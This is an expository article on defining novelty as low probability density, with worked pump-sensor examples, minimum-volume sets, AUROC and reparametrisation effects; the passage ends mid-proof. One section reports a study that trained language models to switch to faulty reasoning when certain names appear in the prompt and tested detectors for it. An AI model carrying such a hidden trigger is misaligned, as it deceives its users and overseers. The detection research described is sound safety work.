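# Novelty as low probability density: defining novel states under an unknown training distribution and estimating them from samples

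## What it means for a state to be novel

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation fits with observations gathered under ordinary conditions. Engineers use it to monitor machines and to flag inputs on which a trained machine-learning model may fail. They have many examples of ordinary conditions and few or none of anything else. scikit-learn's guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes the task from outlier detection, in which the training data already contain deviant cases, whereas novelty detection starts from clean data and tests each new observation against them. Novel observations can therefore form a tight cluster, as a hundred readings from the same fault might, as long as the cluster lies where the clean data are sparse.

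A long-standing way of making the idea exact is to call an observation novel when it falls where ordinary observations have low probability density.

### States, samples and densities

Three sensors on a water pump report motor temperature, vibration and water pressure once a minute. A technician keeps the readings from 30 days in which the pump worked properly. Each set of three readings is a state, a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per sensor. The recorded states are the normal states, and they form a sample of size $n = 43{,}200$.

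Another month would have given different numbers in much the same pattern. Statisticians describe that pattern with a probability distribution, the training distribution $p$, from which the normal states were drawn. The technician cannot observe $p$ directly and has to infer it from the 43,200 recorded points. Because $p$ also reflects the conditions during the recording, a state that is rare under $p$ does not necessarily indicate a fault. If the month was January, for example, a sound pump will produce such states in a heat wave.

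When a quantity varies continuously, any single exact value has probability zero. The chance that the motor temperature equals 60.2 degrees to infinitely many decimal places is nil, and the same goes for every other value. Only ranges have positive probability, and density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. The probability that a state falls in a region $A$ is

$$P(A)=\int_A p(x)\,dx,$$

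which for a small region of volume $V$ around a state $x$ comes to about $p(x)V$. Suppose all temperatures between 60.0 and 60.5 degrees are equally likely and no others occur. The density in that range must then be 2 per degree, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. No probability can equal 2. A density can, since it becomes a probability only after multiplication by a width: the chance of a reading between 60.1 and 60.2 degrees is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

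### Three meanings of "novel"

People call a thing novel when it has never occurred before, when it is unlike anything before it, or when it is improbable given what usually occurs. A state can be novel in one of these senses and not in another. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) reviews formal versions of all three from psychology and machine learning.

"Never seen before" is closest to the dictionary. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, write it as an indicator function, which equals 1 if an event belongs to the set known at time $t$ and 0 if it does not; an event with value 0 is novel at that time. Where there are only a few distinct states this works well, and counting turns it into a matter of degree. A 2021 study of human exploration, *Novelty is not surprise*, used an environment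 with 11 states and made novelty a decreasing function of

$$\frac{C+1}{t+11},$$

where $C$ is the number of times a participant has met the state in $t$ steps. Five meetings in 5 steps give 6/16, or about 0.38. Five meetings in 500 steps give about 0.012, so the state is far more novel in the longer history, although the count is the same.

The idea fails for the pump. Any exact value has probability zero, so the next state of a sound pump will almost surely differ from all 43,200 on file. Every new state then counts as novel, and the label doesn't distinguish between them. Real sensors round their readings, but this helps only to a limited extent. With 1,000 levels per sensor there are a billion possible states, and a month of recording can cover at most 0.004% of them. Sound states cluster, so some would repeat, but how many depends on how coarsely the sensors round. *Unifying Count-Based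 Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), a paper on artificial agents that explore their surroundings, describes the same problem, noting that the number of earlier visits to a state is "almost always zero" and so can't be used to measure how novel the state is.

One repair is to replace identity with resemblance, so that a state is novel if it is not close enough to any stored state. The psychologist D. E. Berlyne, whom Barto and colleagues discuss, pointed out that even a man taller than any seen before has a place on a familiar scale, and that an adult's new experiences always bear some resemblance to old ones. Clustering methods measure how far a new item lies from the centre of each existing group. Teuvo Kohonen's "novelty filter" removes from an observation whatever a weighted sum of stored observations can reproduce, and counts the remainder as new. *Vendi Novelty Scores for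 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) scores an item by how much it raises the diversity of the stored collection, without a density model. Each of these methods needs a measure of similarity, and a yes-or-no verdict also needs a cut-off for "close enough".

The "improbable" definition adapts frequency to continuous states by counting the states near $x$, because the count of exact matches is useless. We can draw a small box around $x$, find the share of the normal states that lie inside, and divide by the volume of the box. If the volume is 0.01 in the sensors' units and 432 of the 43,200 states fall inside, the share is 0.01 and the density is roughly 1. If only 4 fall inside, the density is roughly 0.009. With more data and smaller boxes, this ratio approaches $p(x)$. Density does for continuous states what frequency does for 11 discrete ones, and a state is ε-novel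 when its density is below a chosen threshold ε.

A state can closely resemble earlier states and still have a low probability density. Suppose the pump restarted three times during the month, and each restart produced one distinctive reading. A fourth restart would produce a reading much like those three, so it would be familiar. Yet such readings make up only 3 in 43,200, and their density may well fall below ε. Barto and colleagues raise a similar objection to defining novelty by density. An event that happened once and stood out may be vividly memorable, and therefore familiar, while its estimated probability stays low. They call low probability "a poor model of what novelty really is", though perhaps a good method for machine learning. They associate it instead with surprise, the mismatch between an expectation and what happens. The usual novelty score, $-\log p(x)$, supports their view,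 since it has the same form as surprisal in information theory. Brain researchers still distinguish the two concepts. *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty*, a 2026 meta-analysis, treats novelty as the lack of earlier encounters and surprise as a violated expectation.

This is an objection to the word "novelty" more than to the method. A technician who wants to know whether the file holds a precedent for the fourth restart should measure distance. One who wants to know whether it holds enough similar data to rely on should look at density, and three examples are few. Barto and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that a probability model must be able to represent every possible observation in advance, whereas some real novelties fit none of the existing categories. They allow that an artificial system can avoid this problem by defining its space as all possible raw sensor readings. The pump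 monitor does this with its three readings, but it can't represent anything about the pump that those readings don't capture.

### Where the density notion came from

Two papers from 1994 set the pattern for density-based novelty detection in neural networks, and practical monitoring problems prompted both. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled a training set of "normal" system states with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

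$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,N(x;\,m_k,\,S_k).$$

Here $m_k$ is the centre of the $k$-th bell, $S_k$ describes its width and tilt, and the weights $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1. For the pump, one bell might cover night-time running and another the morning peak. Their method added bells during training instead of fixing the number beforehand, and reused the threshold from training as the boundary between normal and novel. This left fewer numbers for the user to set. They tested the method on detecting epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

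*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addresses the difficulty of showing that a useful network will stay reliable in routine use. Its example is a network that monitors oil flow in multi-phase pipelines. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data are one source of error, so Bishop studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the output, and described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty. Training data constrain a network's behaviour where they are plentiful, but the network has to extrapolate where they are sparse. Novelty in this sense indicates that the network's output may be unreliable, not necessarily that the oil flow is abnormal.

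Density at least addresses directly how familiar a state is, whereas a classifier can be confident about a state unlike any in its training data. A classifier trained to tell night-time running from the morning peak gives two probabilities that add up to 1, because it assumes there are no other possibilities. Given readings from a seized motor, it still divides the whole probability between the two, perhaps 0.99 to 0.01. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this criticism of a large modern literature that uses classifiers' uncertainty or internal features to detect unfamiliar inputs. It argues that these classifiers learn to separate the known classes, not to detect whether a point came from another distribution.

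### Novelty relative to a task, an observer or a set of classes

The density notion takes no account of what anyone wants from the pump. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, put purpose at the centre. Their definition has three ingredients: the experience $E_t$, meaning all the states met up to time $t$; a dissimilarity function $D$ suited to the task; and a threshold $\delta$. A state $x$ is novel if even the most similar state in the experience is too dissimilar:

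$$\min_{w\in E_t} D(w,x)>\delta.$$

This defines novelty as being "unlike anything seen", with likeness measured relative to the task. Two physically different states can have zero dissimilarity if the difference does not matter to the task. Different choices of $D$ and $\delta$ give different theories of novelty, and there are infinitely many for any one task.

Novelty also depends on whether one considers the world, the observations that reach an agent through its sensors, or the agent's own verdict, a distinction made by Boult and colleagues. A hairline crack that changes none of the three sensor readings would be an imperceptible novelty, and a density over those readings would miss it. A loose wire that sends absurd temperatures from an unchanged pump would be what they call a faux novelty, which the same density would flag as novel.

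Their worked example is CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, but not gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of the push. To compute the dissimilarity $D$, they start two worlds from the same observed state, apply the same action in both, and average the squared difference between the states that follow. Two states from the same world therefore always have zero dissimilarity, however unusual the starting position of the pole. They reject plain distance between states because it depends on the choice of units and ignores how much each variable matters. When they changed the hidden quantities, an agent that kept acting on its old assumptions did just as well under a wide range of values for gravity or pole length, but did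 worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart. All these changes are novelties, but only the sideways force produced much regret, their term for the extra loss compared with the best possible action.

A density over single states classifies nearly the opposite cases as novel. It flags a rare starting angle in an unchanged world, and it may miss a change in gravity if each state looks ordinary on its own. Redefining the state to include two successive observations and the action between them resolves part of this disagreement, because the altered motion then becomes improbable. The remaining disagreement is about relevance. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents in open-ended worlds, calls novelty "intrinsically agent-relative" and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the height of a lamp is novel but irrelevant. A density doesn't account for relevance,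 so the user doesn't have to specify in advance which differences matter. Boult and colleagues themselves advise care in specifying them, because a novel state can affect a task in unpredictable ways.

Much of the work on image recognition uses novelty more narrowly, to mean a new class. *Novel Class Discovery* (2023) defines novelty detection as determining whether a test observation comes from a class absent from the training set. By this definition, a horse is novel to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, but a charcoal drawing of a cat is not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift and changes in the style or setting of inputs covariate shift. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers call only new classes out-of-distribution, while others include changes of style and context. A density over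 inputs cannot distinguish the horse from the drawing, since both may lie where training images are scarce. A new class may also go undetected if its members look like those of old classes.

### False alarms, missed novelties and AUROC

Whatever definition of novelty is used, a detector in practice gives each state a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm on a state that came from the training distribution, and the false alarm rate α is the probability of a false alarm on a new state drawn from that distribution. A missed novelty is a novel state that raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces missed novelties but increases false alarms.

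At one reading a minute, a false-alarm rate of α = 0.01 means about 14 false alarms a day from a healthy pump. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is novel and the detector catches 90% of those. Then 10,000 readings produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

Researchers commonly compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel states detected against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel state scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose four normal states score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three novel states score 4, 6 and 7. The novel state scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 11/12,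 or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUROC compares pairs of states, one normal and one novel, so it doesn't reflect how rare novel states are. The detector that sends the technician downstairs for a hundred false alarms can still have an excellent AUROC. When novel states are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account what fraction of the alarms are genuine. Both measures also require examples of novel states. The technician can estimate false alarms from held-out normal readings, but a month of trouble-free running contains no faults from which to estimate how many the detector would miss. The tester has to draw novel states from some alternative distribution $q$, and the result depends on which one they choose. The same pump monitor could have an AUROC close to 1 against seized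 motors and barely above 0.5 against a slow leak.

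## The definition: density below a threshold

A state $x$ is ε-novel when its density under the training distribution is lower than a chosen positive number ε:

$$p(x)<\varepsilon.$$

The threshold ε divides the possible states into the set of ε-novel states, $N_\varepsilon=\{x:p(x)<\varepsilon\}$, and the level set, $L_\varepsilon=\{x:p(x)\ge\varepsilon\}$. The level set may consist of several separate regions. A threshold on the novelty score gives the same split, because $p(x)<\varepsilon$ exactly when $-\log p(x)>-\log\varepsilon$.

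In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) state the problem in a general form, starting from the common idea that anomalies are not concentrated. An unknown distribution generates the data, and a known reference measure μ assigns a volume to each region. The density is probability per unit of μ, and a state is anomalous when its density is at or below the threshold ε. For the pump, μ is ordinary volume in the space of sensor readings, which many popular methods use implicitly. Steinwart and colleagues stress that μ and ε jointly define the anomalies, since changing μ changes the density of the same distribution and therefore which states fall below ε.

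In this formulation, a detector estimates the level set from a sample. Its error is the volume, measured by μ, of the region where the estimate and the true level set disagree. Nobody can compute this error, because the true level set is unknown, and Steinwart and colleagues strongly doubt that any method could estimate it from test data with guaranteed accuracy. They therefore recast the problem as classification, where the error can be estimated.

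For discrete states μ simply counts them, as O'Neill (2022), in *Smallest covering regions and highest density regions for discrete distributions*, explains. One state then has volume 1, its density equals its probability, and it is ε-novel when that probability is below ε. With ε = 0.01, at most 100 states can avoid the label, since 101 states with probability 0.01 or more would add up to more than 1. The same limit holds for continuous states. Every point of the level set has density at least ε, so

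$$\varepsilon\,\mu(L_\varepsilon)\le P(L_\varepsilon)\le 1,$$

and the level set has a volume of at most $1/\varepsilon$.

Some states are partly discrete. A pump that is idle for a third of the day has a pressure reading of exactly zero a third of the time, so a single point, which has zero length, has positive probability. Steinwart and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by taking the densities of both $P$ and μ relative to an auxiliary measure, such as their average, and dividing the density of $P$ by that of μ. The ratio is infinite at zero pressure, so a zero reading is not novel for any value of ε.

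### A worked case: the standard normal distribution

Suppose that motor temperature is the only reading, measured in degrees above or below its usual value, and that it follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2},$$

with a peak of about 0.40 per degree at $x=0$. Let ε be 0.05 per degree. Taking logarithms, $p(x)<0.05$ exactly when

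$$x^2>-2\ln 0.05-\ln 2\pi\approx 5.99-1.84=4.15,$$

so the ε-novel temperatures are those more than about 2.04 degrees from the usual value. Together they have a probability of about 4.2%. The closeness of 0.05 and 4.2% is a coincidence, since one is a density and the other a probability. Of the 43,200 readings in the technician's file, about 1,800 would be ε-novel.

### Choosing the false alarm rate instead

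Few people have a feeling for what density is low. The technician knows how many false alarms a day are tolerable, and can start from there, by choosing the false alarm rate α and letting ε be the density level that leaves probability α below it:

$$P\big(p(X)<\varepsilon\big)=\alpha,$$

where $X$ is a fresh state from the training distribution. In other words, each state has a density, those densities have a distribution of their own, and ε is the point that cuts off its lowest α. For the standard normal distribution and α = 0.05, the cut falls at ±1.96 degrees, where the density is about 0.058.

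Menon and Williamson (2018), in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, describe these as the two ways to pose low-density detection. A state is anomalous if its density is low in absolute terms when the user fixes ε, or low compared with the densities of other states when the user fixes α. They find fixing α appealing because the user doesn't have to know the range of the density beforehand.

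The right α depends on the application. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) suggests a larger α where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and warns against it in monitoring tasks that produce a lot of data. These suggestions conflict for the pump, because it sends a reading every minute and a missed fault may ruin the motor.

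### The level set as the smallest set

Many regions hold 95% of the probability, and raising an alarm for every state outside any one of them would give a false alarm rate of 5%. The level set is the smallest such region. Statisticians call the smallest region with a given probability a minimum-volume set, which *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) credits to Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997). A small region is desirable because novel states inside it go undetected. If novel states were equally likely to appear anywhere, the smallest region would miss the fewest.

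The level set from the worked case runs from −2.04 to 2.04 and is 4.08 degrees long. Moving its lower end up to −1.8 removes a strip 0.24 degrees wide that holds 1.5% of the probability. To recover that 1.5% on the other side, where the density is below 0.05 and falling, the upper end has to move from 2.04 to about 2.54, which adds 0.50 degrees. The new interval holds the same probability but is 4.34 degrees long.

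The general proof makes the same exchange. Let $L$ be the level set at ε, with probability $1-\alpha$, and let $C$ be any other set with at least that probability. Turning $L$ into $C$ means giving up $L\setminus C$, the points in $L$ but not in $C$, and taking in $C\setminus L$. Because $C$ holds at least as much probability as $L$, the points taken in have at least as much probability as those given up. Every point given up has density at least ε, and every point taken in has density below ε. Therefore

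$$\varepsilon\,\mu(L\setminus C)\;\le\;P(L\setminus C)\;\le\;P(C\setminus L)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\mu(C\setminus L).$$

Dividing by ε shows that the exchange adds at least as much volume as it removes, so $C$ is at least as large as $L$. The last inequality is strict unless $C\setminus L$ has zero volume, so $C$ is strictly larger than $L$ unless the two differ only by a set of zero volume.

An exact formula for the extra volume appears in Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*. Ohn states it for the density of an outcome given some known conditions, but the algebra is the same for a plain density:

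$$\mu(C)-\mu(L)=\frac{P(C)-(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{C\triangle L}|p-\varepsilon|\,d\mu,$$

where $C\triangle L$ contains the points that belong to exactly one of the two sets. The first term is the volume spent on holding more probability than required. The integral is the cost of a bad shape, and each misplaced point adds to it in proportion to the gap between its density and ε. In the shifted interval the first term is zero, and the bad shape accounts for the whole 0.26 degrees.

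The difference in size can be much greater when the density has two peaks, a case Ohn also uses. Say the motor runs at about 55 degrees at night and about 65 in the morning, for equal lengths of time, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. The smallest set with 95% of the probability consists of two intervals, 53.0 to 57.0 and 63.0 to 67.0, with a total length of about 7.8 degrees. A single interval centred on 60 must run from 53.4 to 66.6, more than 13 degrees, and nearly half of it is the empty gap between the two smaller intervals. A reading of 60 degrees is among the most novel in that range, even though it is the average of the training distribution.

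Steinwart and colleagues connect the level set to the excess mass, $P(C)-\varepsilon\,\mu(C)$. Each point contributes its density minus ε, so the total is greatest when $C$ contains exactly the points with density above ε. ε is therefore the minimum probability per unit of volume that a region must add to be worth including. In the worked case, lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point requires roughly 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 degrees of extra length.

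### What happens when the distribution spreads out

For a single, unchanging distribution, fixing ε and fixing α can label the same states novel, since each α corresponds to some ε. The results differ when the distribution changes or when one setting has to work for several machines. The table shows normal distributions with different standard deviations, first with ε held at 0.05 per degree and then with α held at 0.05.

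| Standard deviation (degrees) | ε = 0.05: novel beyond | ε = 0.05: share of normal states flagged | α = 0.05: novel beyond | α = 0.05: resulting ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.30 | 0.3% | ±0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1 | ±2.04 | 4.2% | ±1.96 | 0.058 |
| 2 | ±3.33 | 9.6% | ±3.92 | 0.029 |
| 5 | ±4.83 | 33% | ±9.80 | 0.012 |
| 8 | every state | 100% | ±15.7 | 0.0073 |

With ε fixed, a pump whose temperature varies by 8 degrees sets off an alarm at every reading, because even the peak of its density is slightly under 0.05. The limit on volume means that a level set at 0.05 per degree can't be longer than 20 degrees, so when temperatures range far more widely than that, most of them must fall outside it. With α fixed, the boundary widens with the spread and the number of false alarms stays the same.

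Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, prefer to specify a probability rather than a density level. They find this "much more reasonable and intuitive" because the density is generally unknown. They add that rescaling μ, for example by changing units, changes the level set for a given ε but not the minimum-volume set.

These are good reasons for a technician who wants a steady workload to choose a fixed α, but a fixed ε still has some merit when the concern is whether the file contains enough comparable data. Around a temperature with density 0.05, a window a tenth of a degree wide contains about 43,200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 216 of the recorded readings. If the standard deviation is 8 degrees, no temperature has that many neighbours, and a fixed ε reveals the shortage. A fixed α hides it, since it classes 95% of states as ordinary however thinly the data cover them. On a very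 steady pump, a fixed α has the opposite fault and flags a departure of 0.2 degrees.

### Flat parts and ties

The recipe for turning α into ε can fail where the density is flat. In the earlier example, temperatures are spread evenly between 60.0 and 60.5 degrees, with a density of 2 per degree. A threshold of 2 flags none of these temperatures and a threshold of 2.01 flags all of them, so the false alarm rate jumps from 0 to 1 and no ε gives 5%. The choice between "below ε" and "at or below ε", the wording used by Steinwart and colleagues, usually makes no difference, but it matters where the density is flat and equal to ε.

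Smallest sets still exist in this case, but they are not unique. *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) gives the example of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for which every interval of the required length is a minimum-volume set. For 95% coverage, the lowest 95% of the range and the highest 95% both qualify. Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues (2003), in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, proved that level sets are minimum-volume sets and determined when the converse holds. In Scott and Nowak's version, every minimum-volume set contains all points with density above some level and none with density below it. The sets can differ only in which points exactly at that level they include, and if those points have no volume, the set is unique.

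Discrete distributions always have such jumps. O'Neill's example is a binomial distribution, which can describe the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The results 3 to 7 have a combined probability of 89.1%. Adding either 2 or 8 raises this to 93.5%, so two sets tie as the smallest with at least 90%. A density threshold has to treat 2 and 8 alike because they are equally probable, so it cannot give a false alarm rate between 10.9%, when both are flagged as novel, and 2.1%, when both are accepted.

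The smallest set with at least 90% of the probability may not be unique. For a slightly biased coin, with a 52% chance of heads, O'Neill finds three such sets of six results, each made up of 3 to 7 and one of 8, 2 or 9. The set with 8 exceeds 90% by enough that replacing 8 with the less probable 9 still meets the requirement. O'Neill treats the set with the highest probability, 3 to 8, as the canonical one.

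Theorists usually avoid the problem by assumption. Steinwart and colleagues require the set of points whose density equals the threshold to have zero volume, and Menon and Williamson disregard ties. Ohn describes a procedure that breaks ties with a random number. Applied to the uniform temperatures, it would flag the intended 5% of readings, but it could flag one of two identical readings and not the other.

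A density that is nearly flat around ε causes a milder form of the trouble, since a small change in the threshold, or a small error in the estimated density, then reclassifies many states. To quantify this, Steinwart and colleagues use a condition on the volume of the states whose density is within $t$ of the threshold, which must shrink at least as fast as some power of $t$:

$$\mu\{x:|p(x)-\varepsilon|\le t\}\le C\,t^{\,r}.$$

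Here $C$ and $r$ are positive constants, and a larger $r$ means fewer borderline states. The standard normal distribution has few borderline states at a threshold of 0.05. Temperatures with a density between 0.049 and 0.051 span only 0.04 degrees in total, so an error of 0.001 in the density moves each boundary by about 0.01 degrees.

### Degree, origin and harm

The definition is all-or-nothing. In the worked case, a temperature 2.03 degrees above normal is not novel and one 2.05 degrees above is, although their densities are 0.051 and 0.049. A temperature 6 degrees above normal gets the same label as the one at 2.05, with a density millions of times lower. The novelty score restores the ranking but has no obvious scale. Menon and Williamson propose to report the probability that a fresh normal state has a density as low as the one observed,

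$$\pi(x)=P\big(p(X)\le p(x)\big).$$

$\pi(x)$ is about 4% at 2.05 degrees, 0.3% at 3 degrees and two in a billion at 6 degrees. When there are no ties, flagging states with $\pi(x)<\alpha$ reproduces the threshold for that α. The method needs accurate values only for the anomalous states. The other states just need higher values, so the method doesn't have to model the whole density.

The definition classifies some normal states as novel. The technician's file contains 1,800 temperatures whose density is below the threshold, and the definition correctly classifies them as novel even though they came from a sound pump. An alarm on one of them still counts as a false alarm, because the reading came from the training distribution. People often want to know a state's origin, which its density alone does not settle. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) defines the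 task in terms of origin, as testing whether a new observation came from the reference distribution or a different one. By that definition, a rare reading from a sound pump is not novel, but a reading of 0.3 degrees from a pump with a cracked housing is. Any density threshold that doesn't flag ordinary readings will miss the reading from the cracked pump.

The density at a single state isn't enough to determine the state's origin. Ruff and colleagues note that some authors use separate words for different origins. If the training distribution covers cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. All three lie where the density is low, and the methods for finding them are essentially the same. Ruff and colleagues call them all anomalies.

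Low density also does not imply harm. In the worked case, a motor running 2.5 degrees cooler than usual is exactly as novel as one running 2.5 degrees hotter, though the hotter motor is more likely to worry a technician. Ruff and colleagues mention cancer patients who survive for a very long time, whose records are anomalous and may lead to new insights. Harmful states can also have high density. If a bearing was already wearing out during the month of recording, the vibration it causes has a high density, and the monitor will classify it as ordinary.

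## What low density depends on and what it misses

Even if the technician knew the training distribution exactly, a density threshold would still give some arbitrary verdicts and some unhelpful ones, so more data would not fix them. One cause is the scale used for the sensor readings.

### The same state on two scales

Let $f$ be a smooth, invertible function that converts each state $x$ into new coordinates $f(x)$. The conversion doesn't affect how often anything happens, so a small region keeps its probability. Its volume may change, however, so the new density is

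$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|J_f(x)|},$$

where $J_f(x)$, the Jacobian determinant, gives the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. With only one reading, it is the derivative $f'(x)$. Density falls where the conversion spreads states apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

In the earlier worked case, motor temperature followed a standard normal distribution with a peak density of 0.40 per degree. If the technician records it in tenths of a degree, every reading becomes ten times larger and every density ten times smaller. The peak drops to 0.04, so a threshold left at 0.05 flags every state. Fixing the false alarm rate α instead of the threshold avoids this, as Scott and Nowak noted, because multiplying every reading by the same factor preserves the order of the densities.

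Changing to a scale that stretches some regions more than others can reverse which of two states has the lower density. Engineers report vibration either in millimetres per second or in decibels, which are logarithmic. Suppose that the natural logarithm of the pump's vibration, measured as a multiple of its median, follows a standard normal distribution. With α = 5%, a density threshold on the logarithmic scale flags vibrations below 0.14 or above 7.1 times the median. Converting to the plain scale raises the density at small values and lowers it at large ones, so the same α flags vibrations below 0.026 or above 5.2 times the median. A vibration of 0.1 times the median is therefore novel only in decibels, and one of 6 times the median is novel only in millimetres per second.

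Converting each temperature to its percentile removes all differences in density. The conversion uses the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below $x$. Its derivative is $p(x)$, so the change-of-variables formula divides $p(x)$ by itself. Every state then has density 1, and a threshold can only flag all of them or none.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

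Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, built a general argument on this formula. They argue that a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should give the same answer for a picture of a cat whether the file is a bitmap or a JPEG. They propose that, under the same ideal conditions, no continuous, invertible change of coordinates should alter the result of anomaly detection either. Density thresholds violate this principle even when the density is exactly right.

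The percentile trick also works for several readings. It replaces the first reading by its percentile, the second by its percentile among states with the same first reading, and so on. The result is a uniform distribution over a cube. Le Lan and Dinh then go further and show that a suitable conversion can produce any ranking of the states. Choose a continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, keep all $D$ coordinates except the last, and replace the last one by

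$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The stretch is $p(x)/s(x)$, and dividing $p(x)$ by it gives the new density, $s(x)$. Re-encoding one of the pump's three readings could make a seized motor the densest state on the scale. The paper warns that someone could use re-encoding to manipulate a detector without changing its density model.

Converting the data to a standard distribution, as many methods do, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a conversion that swaps an ordinary state with an outlier but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. They flatten the distribution into a uniform one, rotate the region around the midpoint of the two states, and then undo the flattening. The rotation is a half turn at the two states' distance from the midpoint and fades to nothing further out. It preserves volume, so the uniform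 distribution stays uniform.

These conversions are contrived, and the paper acknowledges that people rarely tamper with their inputs like this. Its more ordinary example uses 15,625 coloured pixels, each described by its red, green and blue values. Nearly all are shades of black, spread over a cube 10 units wide. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each in a cube 1 unit wide. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one and about 1,000 times the probability, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001. A threshold between these values flags the grey pixels, which look almost black, but accepts the white ones, which clearly stand out.

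The usual reply is that the density of each state stays the same if the reference measure μ is converted along with the states, so that a one-degree interval has the same volume whatever numbers label it. The training distribution alone therefore doesn't determine which states are novel. Someone must also choose μ, or a representation in which ordinary volume is meaningful.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making this choice explicit by scoring states with the ratio $p(x)/b(x)$, where $b$ is a background density that describes how anomalies are spread. A conversion divides $p$ and $b$ by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. An ordinary density threshold is the case where $b$ is uniform. Other backgrounds include $p$ blurred with noise and the distribution implied by a file compressor, in which files that compress well are more probable.

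The invariance principle is open to doubt. A technician who records temperature in degrees has some idea of which temperatures are alike, and a conversion that stretches a harmless difference a millionfold discards that knowledge. But this objection holds only when the scale reflects such knowledge, and many scales reflect only how an instrument was built.

### Representation in a language model

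The choice is harder when nobody has an intuitive sense of the coordinates, as with the internal numbers of a language model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names. The normal states came from easy questions with four names from the first group. Detectors fitted to these states had to separate the two kinds of answer on hard questions with new names.

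The researchers described the model's internal state in several ways. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes the prompt. Attribution features estimate how much replacing one component's output with its average would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". The table gives the AUROC on Mistral for one detector, the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the normal data are around a state with how sparse they are around its neighbours.

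| Questions | Activations | Attribution features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.957 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.846 | 0.850 |

On the first dataset, the same detector was close to chance with one representation and nearly perfect with the other. Neither representation was consistently better, so this difference doesn't show in the averages. The scoring rule mattered less. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of two rules applied to activations had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 when one detector used activations and the other used attribution features.

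An earlier version of the test had only one name in each group, and detection was easier on most of the datasets. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were responding to the novelty of the unfamiliar name rather than to the faulty reasoning they were meant to detect. Attribution features also discard much of what the activations contain, so the two representations differ by more than a change of coordinates. The experiment therefore illustrates a broader choice about what to include in a state.

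### The best test for a known alternative

If the purpose of an alarm is to find states that come from somewhere else, the quality of a test depends on where that is. Let $q$ be the density of the alternative distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the test that catches the most states from $q$ at a given false alarm rate. It flags the states with the highest likelihood ratio,

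$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The proof exchanges states between two sets, as the proof about smallest sets did. Let $R$ contain the states with $q(x)>t\,p(x)$, where $t$ is chosen so that $R$ has false alarm rate α, and let $S$ be any other set with a false alarm rate of at most α. Write $P$ and $Q$ for probabilities under the two distributions. States in $R$ but not in $S$ have $q>t\,p$, while states in $S$ but not in $R$ have $q\le t\,p$. Therefore

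$$Q(R)-Q(S)=Q(R\setminus S)-Q(S\setminus R)\;\ge\; t\,[P(R)-P(S)]\;\ge\;0,$$

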